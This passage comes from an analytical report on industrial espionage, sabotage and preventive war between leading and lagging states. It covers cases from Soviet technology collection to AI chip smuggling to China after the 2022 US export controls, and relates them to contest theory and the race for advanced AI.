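The Soviet Union ran a larger programme of the same kind. A public CIA report from 1985 described how a central body, the Military-Industrial Commission, collected requests from the weapons ministries and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies. By the CIA's count, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western documents and equipment in the early 1980s. The figure doesn't show how much any project gained. Most of the documents were unclassified, so much of the programme consisted of reading published Western material. The American government was pressing its allies for tighter export controls at the time and had no reason to understate the figures.

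Much of this knowledge came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who worked on technology collection and whom the French called Farewell. He gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents in 1981 and early 1982, which showed what Soviet spies had taken and what they still wanted. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981.

According to Gus Weiss, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council, the United States used the wish list to supply the Soviet Union with faulty goods. Weiss wrote that flawed turbines ended up on a gas pipeline, doctored chips got into military equipment and bad plans disrupted chemical plants. Thomas Reed, another former official, claimed in a 2004 book that sabotaged control software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982.

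The explosion is doubtful. A former head of the KGB in the region said that the only blast there that year was caused by poor construction and that crews repaired the damage within a day. No document or seismic record has been found to support Reed's account. The broader claim about faulty goods is more plausible because Weiss was directly involved, though he had an interest in the operation looking clever. If it is true, the leading state carried out the sabotage, and the lagging state's theft made it possible. A state that steals designs it can't fully check has to trust that nobody has tampered with them. Kurchatov's physicists could test what Soviet spies sent from Los Alamos against their own calculations, but engineers at a chemical plant waiting for a Western control system probably had no comparable way to check it.

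The Soviet Union also had trouble using what it got. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. In the late 1960s, for example, the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and gave up most of its own mainframe designs. East Germany joined in, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. By then IBM was already selling the next generation. The copies could run a large amount of existing IBM software, a real advantage, but the decision committed the Soviet bloc to following IBM several years behind. It is unclear whether Soviet designers would have done better on their own.

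### Chinese theft from Western companies

From the mid-2000s, Western security experts reported a sharp rise in computer intrusions that seemed to come from China (Ford, 2013, *Cyber Espionage and China's Dream of National "Return"*). A hacker can copy more in one night than a Stasi informant delivered in a career. Two well-known cases show how much the results of such thefts can vary.

Nortel was a Canadian maker of telephone-network equipment. In 2004 it discovered that intruders had stolen the passwords of several executives, including the chief executive, and had been reading its files since at least 2000. They took technical papers, research reports and business plans. Brian Shields, who led the company's investigation, traced the downloads to internet addresses in China. Nortel changed the passwords but did little more, and the intruders stayed for years. The company filed for bankruptcy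 in 2009.

Shields believes that the hacking contributed to the collapse. It may have, but Nortel had also lost most of its market value when the technology bubble burst and then gone through an accounting scandal. People have often suspected Huawei, a Chinese competitor that grew quickly in the same years. Huawei denies involvement, and nobody has shown publicly who received the files.

The theft from American Superconductor is much better documented. The company, based in Massachusetts, wrote the software that controlled wind turbines built by Sinovel, a Chinese manufacturer and by far its largest customer. In 2011 Sinovel suddenly stopped accepting deliveries. It had recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, who copied the source code and adapted it so that Sinovel could run its turbines without paying. Sinovel needed his knowledge of the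 code as well as the code itself. An Austrian court convicted Karabasevic the same year, and an American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. American prosecutors put the damage at more than $1 billion in lost share value and almost 700 jobs.

Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 known incidents of espionage against American companies between 1995 and 2024. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. The list covers more than stolen technology, and some cases don't look much like a government trying to win a technology race. An employee of the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation gave a Chinese competitor its pricing plans. A technical director at the paint company Valspar downloaded secrets to take to a new job at the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese company.

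The number of known cases also depends on how hard the authorities look. Defendants of Chinese descent made up 17 percent of those charged under the US Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2008, and 52 percent between 2009 and 2015. More theft may well explain some of that rise, but so does more attention from the authorities. In 2018 the Justice Department set up a programme aimed at China, which it ended in 2022 after critics accused it of racial profiling. When Congress passed the act in 1996, one of its worries was France, an ally that wanted its own computer industry and that Americans suspected of spying to get one. This is weak evidence that states other than China also steal technology when they are behind.

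Kao and Tadepalli's main finding is that revenue and research spending at companies that lost secrets fell by about 40 percent within five years. There was no such fall at companies where the theft failed, such as Valspar, where police arrested the employee before he could hand anything over. Thieves presumably chose both sets of companies for similar reasons, so the comparison makes it more likely that the theft itself caused the decline.

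At the level of whole industries, American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 percent over ten years, but Chinese exports in the same industries did not rise, and world exports fell by 10 percent. If these figures are right, theft set the United States back more than it helped China, although helping China was presumably the aim. This may be partly because Chinese companies used what they stole to replace imports, which would not show up in export figures. It is also hard to believe that a few thefts per industry caused a 60 percent fall, and some of these industries may have been declining for other reasons.

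The losses were largest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because the key technologies there are well established, so a stolen one stays valuable for years. If so, companies in fast-moving fields lose less from each theft because the stolen technology is soon out of date. This may apply to frontier AI developers, which spend heavily on research and whose models become outdated within months.

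### Did the 2015 agreement reduce theft?

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover spying on governments or armed forces. It is the closest thing to a test of whether a state that is behind will stop stealing when the leading state pressures it.

The security company FireEye, which tracked dozens of groups it believed were based in China, saw far fewer break-ins by 2016 than in 2013. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking that May. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably ended some of the hacking that officers did on the side for money. FireEye also counted only the intrusions it noticed,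 and the remaining hackers may have become more careful.

The improvement didn't last, and by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. That December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with breaking into companies that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave them a way into dozens of clients. According to the indictment, the two worked with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Much of the hacking seems to have moved from the army to the ministry.

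China was behind the United States in most advanced technologies throughout these years, so the gap can't explain why theft fell and then rose again. The threat of charges and sanctions, together with changes inside the Chinese state, fits the timing better. Being behind may give a state a lasting motive to steal, but how much it steals depends on the penalties it expects.

### Why a stolen design may not be enough

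The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli doubt that theft can close the gap in advanced weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that as technology becomes more complex, copying it takes more of the skills and facilities that went into making it, until imitation no longer saves much time or money. Many scholars had assumed that states that are behind have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli respond that this was truer a century ago.

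"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made older battleships obsolete. It did so within a few years because its steelworks, shipyards and gunmakers already had most of what the job required. China, the paper argues, has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite far better access to information about them than Germany had about the *Dreadnought*. Chinese hackers had stolen data on the F-22 and F-35, and a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping them. China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, more than a decade after the F-22, and the early ones flew with Russian engines.

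A drawing of a jet engine shows the shape of a turbine blade, but not how to cast thousands of blades without flaws. People learn that by failing repeatedly, and much of what they learn never gets written down. Gilli and Gilli's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) argues that China has to go through a long and costly process of trial and error before it can build the best weapons, and that shortcuts are of limited help.

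Gilli and Gilli's argument about theft fits the East German results, where stolen reports helped little in the industries that were furthest behind. It has been less accurate as a forecast. China has since built J-20s in large numbers with its own engines, and two new types of Chinese combat aircraft appeared in public in December 2024. This doesn't refute the argument, because China spent the intervening years on the kind of trial and error that Gilli and Gilli said it would need. However, Germany around 1910 was one of the strongest industrial countries in the world and China around 2000 was not, so some of the difference between their two cases may come from the countries rather than the complexity of the weapons.

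### Which of this applies to software

Part of the argument does not apply to software. A copy of a program is identical to the original and costs almost nothing to make, so the thief has no production line to master. The program also incorporates what its makers learned through trial and error. A thief with the right hardware can run a stolen program or a model's weights the same day, without the learning needed to build a jet engine from stolen plans.

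Other parts of the argument still hold. A large program is as complex as many machines, and a thief who wants to change or repair it has to understand it, which is why Sinovel needed Karabasevic as well as the code. Software also goes out of date quickly, so a state that steals a program but can't develop it further will need to steal the next version too, as the Soviet bloc found with IBM's computers.

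Gilli and Gilli's argument applies most fully to hardware. Advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, are among the hardest things in the world to manufacture, and making them takes factory experience that spies can't easily copy. The argument applies only partly to the code and methods that developers use to train a model. These are easy to copy, but they are written for particular chips and data, and a team without experience of large training runs would probably waste a lot of computing time before getting them to work. A Chinese developer with its own chips and engineers is much better placed to use them than a state with neither.

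## What theories of contests and preventive war predict

Economists and political scientists both have theories of when a competitor harms its rival instead of improving itself, but the theories differ on which side is likely to attack. Economists study contests such as promotions and football matches, in which the weaker side tends to foul the stronger one. Political scientists study preventive wars, which are meant to stop a rival from growing stronger and are often started by the stronger side.

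### Sabotage in contests

In economics, a contest is a competition in which everybody spends effort or money to win a prize and nobody gets back what they spent. Patent races, elections and wars are all examples. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) studied workers whose pay depends on how they rank against each other. These workers can get ahead by working harder or by making colleagues do worse, for instance by withholding information. Lazear concluded that companies should pay winners and losers somewhat more equally, because a smaller prize makes sabotage less tempting. But a smaller prize also makes hard work less tempting, which limits how far companies should go.

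Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, surveyed the research that followed. In the standard model a contestant's expected payoff is

w + p(e, s) × Δw − c(e, s)

where w is what a loser gets, Δw is the extra amount the winner gets, p is the chance of winning, e is honest effort, s is sabotage and c is the cost of both. The chance of winning also depends on what the rivals do. A contestant who wants the highest payoff keeps adding sabotage until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Sabotage should therefore increase when the prize grows or when sabotage gets cheaper. Being behind matters only if it changes what sabotage gains or costs compared with honest effort.

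Evidence from sport supports both predictions. When the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams committed more fouls. In judo, a 2009 rule change reduced the penalty for unfairly breaking up an opponent's attack. Amegashie's *Sabotage in Contests* (2013) describes a study of 1,422 world championship fights in which fighters did this considerably more often after the change. Weaker fighters did it more than stronger ones, and mostly to stronger opponents.

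Contestants with several rivals usually sabotage the ablest one, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler. The same logic applies in a shooting match among three people, where the two poorer shots both aim at the best one, who may therefore not be the most likely to survive. But it can help to target the other team's weakest member in a contest between teams, or to eliminate weak rivals early in a contest with several rounds.

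The possibility of sabotage also lowers honest effort. People who expect others to wreck their work have less reason to do it well, and they may hold back in the early rounds to avoid becoming a target. The most capable contestants may not enter the contest at all. In one experiment the survey describes, people on a fixed wage worked harder when they learned how they ranked. When they could also pay to damage each other's results, they put in significantly less effort.

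Chowdhury and Gürtler count stealing a rival's information as sabotage, and give the Watergate break-in as an example. But in these models, technology theft usually works more like a way to raise one's own output with little effort.

### When sabotage is the cheaper route

Suppose a laggard's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides, a formula that economists often use for patent races and lobbying. If the laggard has a strength of 1 and the leader 3, the laggard's chance is 25 percent. It could raise that to 40 percent either by doubling its own strength (2/5) or by using sabotage to halve the leader's (1/2.5), so it should choose whichever takes fewer resources.

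The leader faces the same choice. It can double its own strength, which gives it a 6/7 chance of winning, or halve the laggard's, which gives it a 3/3.5 chance. Either way, its chance rises from 75 to about 86 percent. Because only the ratio of the two strengths matters in this formula, being behind does not by itself make sabotage more attractive than honest effort.

If anything, the example suggests that leaders should be the saboteurs. The laggard, with one unit to the leader's three, can double its relative strength by building one unit or by destroying one and a half of the leader's. The leader can do the same by building three units or destroying half a unit. If destroying a unit takes as much effort as building one, the laggard should build and the leader should sabotage. A laggard turns to sabotage only where building has become the harder way to catch up, perhaps because nobody will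 sell it the parts it needs. Sabotage can also take little effort if a single attack damages a share of the leader's units, however many there are, as a computer worm that spreads through all of a company's data centres might.

Adding another laggard makes sabotage less attractive. If the leader has a strength of 3 and two laggards have 1 each, each laggard has a 20 percent chance of winning. A laggard can raise its chance to 33 percent by doubling its own strength, but only to 29 percent by halving the leader's, and the other laggard's chance then rises to 29 percent too, without any effort. Kai Konrad, whose work Amegashie summarises, argued in 2000 that sabotage should be rarer in contests with many players for this reason. If Russia sabotaged American AI companies, for example, much of the benefit would probably go to China.

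### Do underdogs really foul more?

Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013), in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, tested whether weaker sides use more sabotage in German professional football. According to a short summary of the research, *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants* (Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues), the study covers 765 top-division matches between 2005 and 2008 and uses betting odds to measure how strongly each team was expected to win. It measures honest effort by each team's share of successful tackles and sabotage by its share of fouls. Favourites won more tackles fairly, and underdogs committed more fouls. Deutscher and colleagues explain this by the better team's higher return on honest effort, which leaves it with less to gain from fouling.

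Weaker teams may also foul more because they usually spend more of the match without the ball, and players mostly foul when they are trying to win it back. Many fouls are just mistimed tackles.

Grund and Hirsch (2026), in *Dirty Air, Dirty Play*, get around part of this problem by using air pollution, which changes from match to match for reasons unrelated to the teams' plans. Their data cover 71,710 appearances by outfield players over 15 German seasons. When fine particles rose by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, players committed 0.6 to 0.9 percent more fouls, depending on the size of the particles. Most of the increase came from weaker teams. Grund and Hirsch think that dirty air impairs weaker players more, and that these players foul to make up for it. But the effect is tiny, and the extra fouls may instead be late tackles by players who are short of breath.

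How far behind a team is during the match also matters. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023) found that yellow cards were most common when one goal separated the teams, and that fouls became rarer as the margin grew. Favourites who were losing badly were also more inclined to break the rules than underdogs who were losing. So a team that expects to lead but falls behind may be more prone to sabotage than one used to trailing. British horse racing also suggests that close contests encourage sabotage. Jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses in handicap races, where the better horses carry more weight to even up the chances.

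Sabotage is easier to measure in a laboratory. In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (2004), Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues put 90 students in Bonn into groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, the players first decided whether to sabotage each of the other two. Sabotage made effort more expensive for the victim. Each player then chose an effort level from 0 to 300, and a wheel of fortune picked the winner, with each player's chance proportional to their effort. Favourites paid less for effort than underdogs. The instructions never used the word "sabotage", and the players did not learn who had harmed them.

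| Group | Who could sabotage whom | How often they did |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourites | Favourite against favourite | 48% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite against favourite | 61% |
| | Favourite against underdog | 55% |
| | Underdog against favourite | 50% |
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog against favourite | 74% |
| | Underdog against underdog | 67% |
| | Favourite against underdog | 50% |

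Underdogs sabotaged a lone favourite far more often than they sabotaged either of two favourites. Harbring and colleagues call the lower rate against two favourites resignation, meaning that a clearly outclassed player stops trying. Favourites seemed to sabotage each other a little more than they sabotaged the underdog, but the evidence is weak, and the gap between 74 and 67 percent could easily be chance.

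According to the model, every player should have sabotaged the others in every round, because sabotage cost only 5 units of play money and winning brought 1,000 more than losing. Players did so only about half to three quarters of the time. They may have disliked harming others, or, since the same three people met in every round, they may have hoped the others would hold back too. The stakes were also small, since 1,000 units were worth 83 cents. In additional sessions where players learned who had sabotaged them, they sabotaged less, but victims tended to retaliate.

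### The commitment problem

Political scientists find war puzzling because it is expensive, so two states should normally be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives the example of a strong state with an 80 percent chance of beating a weak one. Both would do better if the weak state handed over 80 percent of what they dispute.

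James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why such deals can fail. The two states may disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't and has reasons to bluff. Or they may agree on the odds today but expect them to change. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to use its new strength, but nobody can force it to keep the promise. This commitment problem is the usual explanation for preventive war.

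Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for two years. A war now would decide who gets it in both years, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The strong state has an 80 percent chance of winning, so it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 from attacking now. The weak state is building a weapon that will cut the strong state's chance to 20 percent next year. The weak state could then expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would leave the strong state at most 30. Even if the weak state gives up everything this year, the strong state gets at most 100 + 30 = 130 by waiting, so it attacks.

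If the weapon would cut the strong state's chance of winning only to 60 percent, the strong state could get up to 170 without fighting, and the two could reach a deal. A preventive war makes sense only if the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses from fighting.

### Why the strong often strike the weak

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add that most large, sudden shifts in power come from decisions to arm. If rivals could see a state deciding to arm, the threat of attack would be enough to deter it, and there would be no war. But a state may arm in secret, hoping to finish a weapon before anyone notices. A rival that knows this may attack on ambiguous evidence, even if the state isn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

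Their argument helps explain why powerful states attack much weaker ones. The powerful state expects to lose little in such a war, and a new weapon would change a weak state's position the most. The formula from the contest example roughly illustrates the difference. If the laggard adds three units of strength, the leader's chance of winning falls by 32 points, from 75 to 43 percent. If the leader adds three units instead, the laggard's chance falls by only 11 points, from 25 to 14 percent. North Korea shows how much a weapon can change a weak state's position. It has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the American population, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Most of the main attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941 also fit this pattern of powerful states attacking much weaker ones.

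But percentage points may not be the right measure of what a state stands to lose. A state with a 25 percent chance of winning can't lose more than 25 points, but its government may fall from power if it loses them. It could therefore be willing to risk more to keep those points than the leading state would to gain them.

### What the two theories predict for AI

Contest theory predicts that states sabotaging AI projects will mostly target American ones, because the United States is ahead. It also predicts more sabotage if governments come to believe that the winner will take everything. Many people expect an unusually large prize from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A state with no realistic chance of building frontier AI should give up, like the outclassed students in Bonn, unless it has another quarrel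 with the leader. China is close enough to gain from slowing the United States down, but it would use sabotage only where that takes fewer resources than building or copying.

The theory of preventive war suggests that the leader may be more likely to attack than a state that has fallen behind. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, asks whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state that already had AGI would be in much the same position as the strong state in the two-year example, with a rival about to catch up.

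Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify a war between nuclear states. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that, to do so, AGI would have to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one the rival launched. Destroying them would mean finding and hitting submarines and mobile launchers among decoys, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. A rival facing near-perfect missile defences could smuggle bombs in. As long as some weapons would get through, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade.

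If Fearon is right, the United States, China and Russia have little to gain from preventive war over AI. His argument does not extend to states without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and governments may disagree with it. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that the risk of war depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so a state that mistakenly fears losing its nuclear deterrent could still attack. The attacker could be a laggard, because it would see itself as the side about to lose power.

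The two theories can both be right if weak and strong states have different means. A state that could not win a war can still carry out covert sabotage, while an open attack is least risky for a state that expects little retaliation. We would then expect laggards to act secretly and leaders to act either secretly or openly.

Football is a poor guide to AI in three respects. A referee sees most fouls and punishes them at once, and the penalties are small and known in advance. A state that sabotages a data centre may escape punishment entirely or start a war. A match ends after about 90 minutes with one result, but nobody knows whether the AI race has an end. Finally, a football team gains nothing when its opponent scores, whereas a laggard that copies the leader benefits from the leader's progress and so has a reason not to sabotage it, as the Soviet Union had during the Manhattan Project.

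Models of preventive war assume that an attack settles the dispute, or at least removes the rival's new strength for a long time. A strike on a data centre would destroy chips that take a long time to replace, but the developer may have copies of its model weights elsewhere and would still have most of its engineers. If the strike delayed the rival by only about half a year, as the American estimates suggest the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites did, the attacker would soon face the same decision again, against a rival with more reason to hide its work. A government also can't easily tell how good a rival's unreleased model is, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this uncertainty makes an attack on mistaken evidence more likely.

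## Chips, engineers and legal alternatives after the 2022 export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of its best AI chips to China, which made it much harder for Chinese companies to catch up by their own effort. Contest theory predicts that a laggard in this position will rely more on other means. The controls are the closest thing to an experiment on this prediction in AI, but their effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Chinese companies would have wanted many more chips from 2023 onwards even without the controls.

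### What the controls restrict

The first rules set limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Fast links matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded the limits, so Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculate about as fast but have slower links, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The US government banned exports of those to China too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence to export them to China. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

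Since then the rules have loosened for some chips and tightened for others. In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to sell China the H200, an improved H100. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned.

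Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy, as long as the chips were in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule that ended this on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on an official performance scale, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Exporters also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

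### How banned chips reach China

In most known smuggling cases, a company outside China buys servers, tells the seller it will use them itself, and sends them on to China. The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US government charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. To fool inspectors, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers so it could move them.

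One of the three, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is at large. In December prosecutors charged another man, Sam Shao, and alleged that some of the smuggling was for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

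In a simpler scheme, prosecuted in Texas in 2025, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with false shipping papers. They received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* also reports that workers for another defendant replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Other prosecutions concern a Florida property company that allegedly bought chips but had never completed a property deal, a planned route through Thailand, and a California businessman accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 servers had reached China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged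 Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

The announcements of the two largest cases describe middlemen who smuggled for money, and do not allege that the Chinese government directed them. But it at least tolerates the trade, since selling the chips is legal inside China. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large suggests that Chinese customs officers openly registered goods that had left Malaysia under a false description.

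Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Russia gets restricted American technology by similar means. Russia is also cut off from legal sales, which suggests that being cut off matters at least as much as being behind.

### Estimating the volume

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the volume of smuggling from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling, assuming that known cases make up between 10 and 80 percent of the total, most likely about 25 percent. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

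On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists found dozens of dealers in 2024, some selling a few chips a month and others thousands a year. Epoch then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median of about 700,000. Combining the estimates from both sides gives its overall estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power.

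| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS. Epoch's export-side estimate depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged chips. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found in its data centres. Epoch treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors now link them. If the prosecutors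 are right, Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

Actual smuggling may still exceed the known cases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, looked for diverted chips in six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

### How a ban creates smuggling

Epoch estimates that chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. Some of this increase came from changes in the rules. In March 2025, a Chinese company could buy H20s as an ordinary customer of Nvidia. If it bought the same chips from abroad in May, somebody probably broke American law, and the purchase counted as smuggling even though the company's demand hadn't changed.

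The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally in the three months after the H20 ban. Many were Blackwells, which had never been legal to sell there. Some buyers seem to have turned to smuggled Blackwells once they could no longer buy the weaker H20 legally. This fits contest theory, though the smuggling may also reflect that Blackwells had only just become widely available.

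The rule on renting will probably produce another jump. In 2025 the Malaysian government looked into a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips and take the models home (Fortune (2025)). Renting chips this way was generally legal. Data centres that already provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies now have 90 days to get a licence. The government also says that some earlier arrangements were illegal, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

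The amount of smuggling on record also depends on politics. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but was slow to restrict sales to it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Some of the trade may be legal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia.

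A fairer test of whether the controls drove China to illicit means would use acts that were crimes both before and after October 2022. Linwei Ding's theft from Google, the best-known from an American AI company, began in May 2022, so the controls can't have caused it.

### Hiring engineers

China was also recruiting foreign experts long before the controls. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered scientists abroad good pay and well-funded laboratories if they moved to China. It recruited more than 7,000 people in its first decade. Some of them kept their old jobs and worked in China part of the time, which caused much of the controversy over the plan. An American jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in 2021 of lying to investigators about his contract with the programme, but prosecutors didn't accuse him of stealing anything. In 2023 Reuters reported that a less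 public programme called Qiming had replaced Thousand Talents, with an emphasis on fields such as chips.

Chinese chipmakers hire from Taiwan and South Korea because engineers there have factory experience that stolen plans can't supply. Liang Mong-song helped develop the manufacturing processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He then worked for Samsung, though TSMC won a court order that kept him away from it for a time. Nothing stopped him from joining SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, as joint head in 2017. SMIC later learned to make considerably more advanced chips.

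Other cases involve theft. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT. They say one former Samsung employee copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Taiwan restricts recruitment for Chinese chip companies, and its investigators accuse SMIC of hiring there through a company registered in Samoa to hide who the employer was. Engineers may in principle take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's documents, although an engineer who remembers the right temperature for a manufacturing step can take that knowledge along without copying anything.

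Researchers also return to China by choice. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist the same year. But returning researchers explain only part of China's progress. A Hoover Institution study of the people behind DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

China tries to keep its own experts from leaving. Besides the limits on DeepSeek's staff, officials told leading AI researchers and company founders to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might give away secrets, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report. These limits suggest that Beijing thinks its companies have knowledge worth protecting, since a country that relied mainly on copying would have less reason to worry about leaks.

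### Chinese chips and cheaper training

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, the Ascend. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power, at least on paper, partly because legal imports from Nvidia fell so much. In 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, and its chips will probably remain three to four years behind through 2030. The main bottleneck for now is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processors that feeds them data.

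Huawei's 2026 chip output relies partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. In 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend chips and found a processor made by TSMC, which is not allowed to supply Huawei and had apparently made it for another customer. So illicit purchases have both competed with China's own chip production and helped it.

Companies with fewer chips can also try to train models with less computing power. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which saves memory and time. To make up for the slow links between its H800 chips, its engineers used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip just to manage data traffic. This was legitimate engineering to work around a limit that the export controls had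 created.

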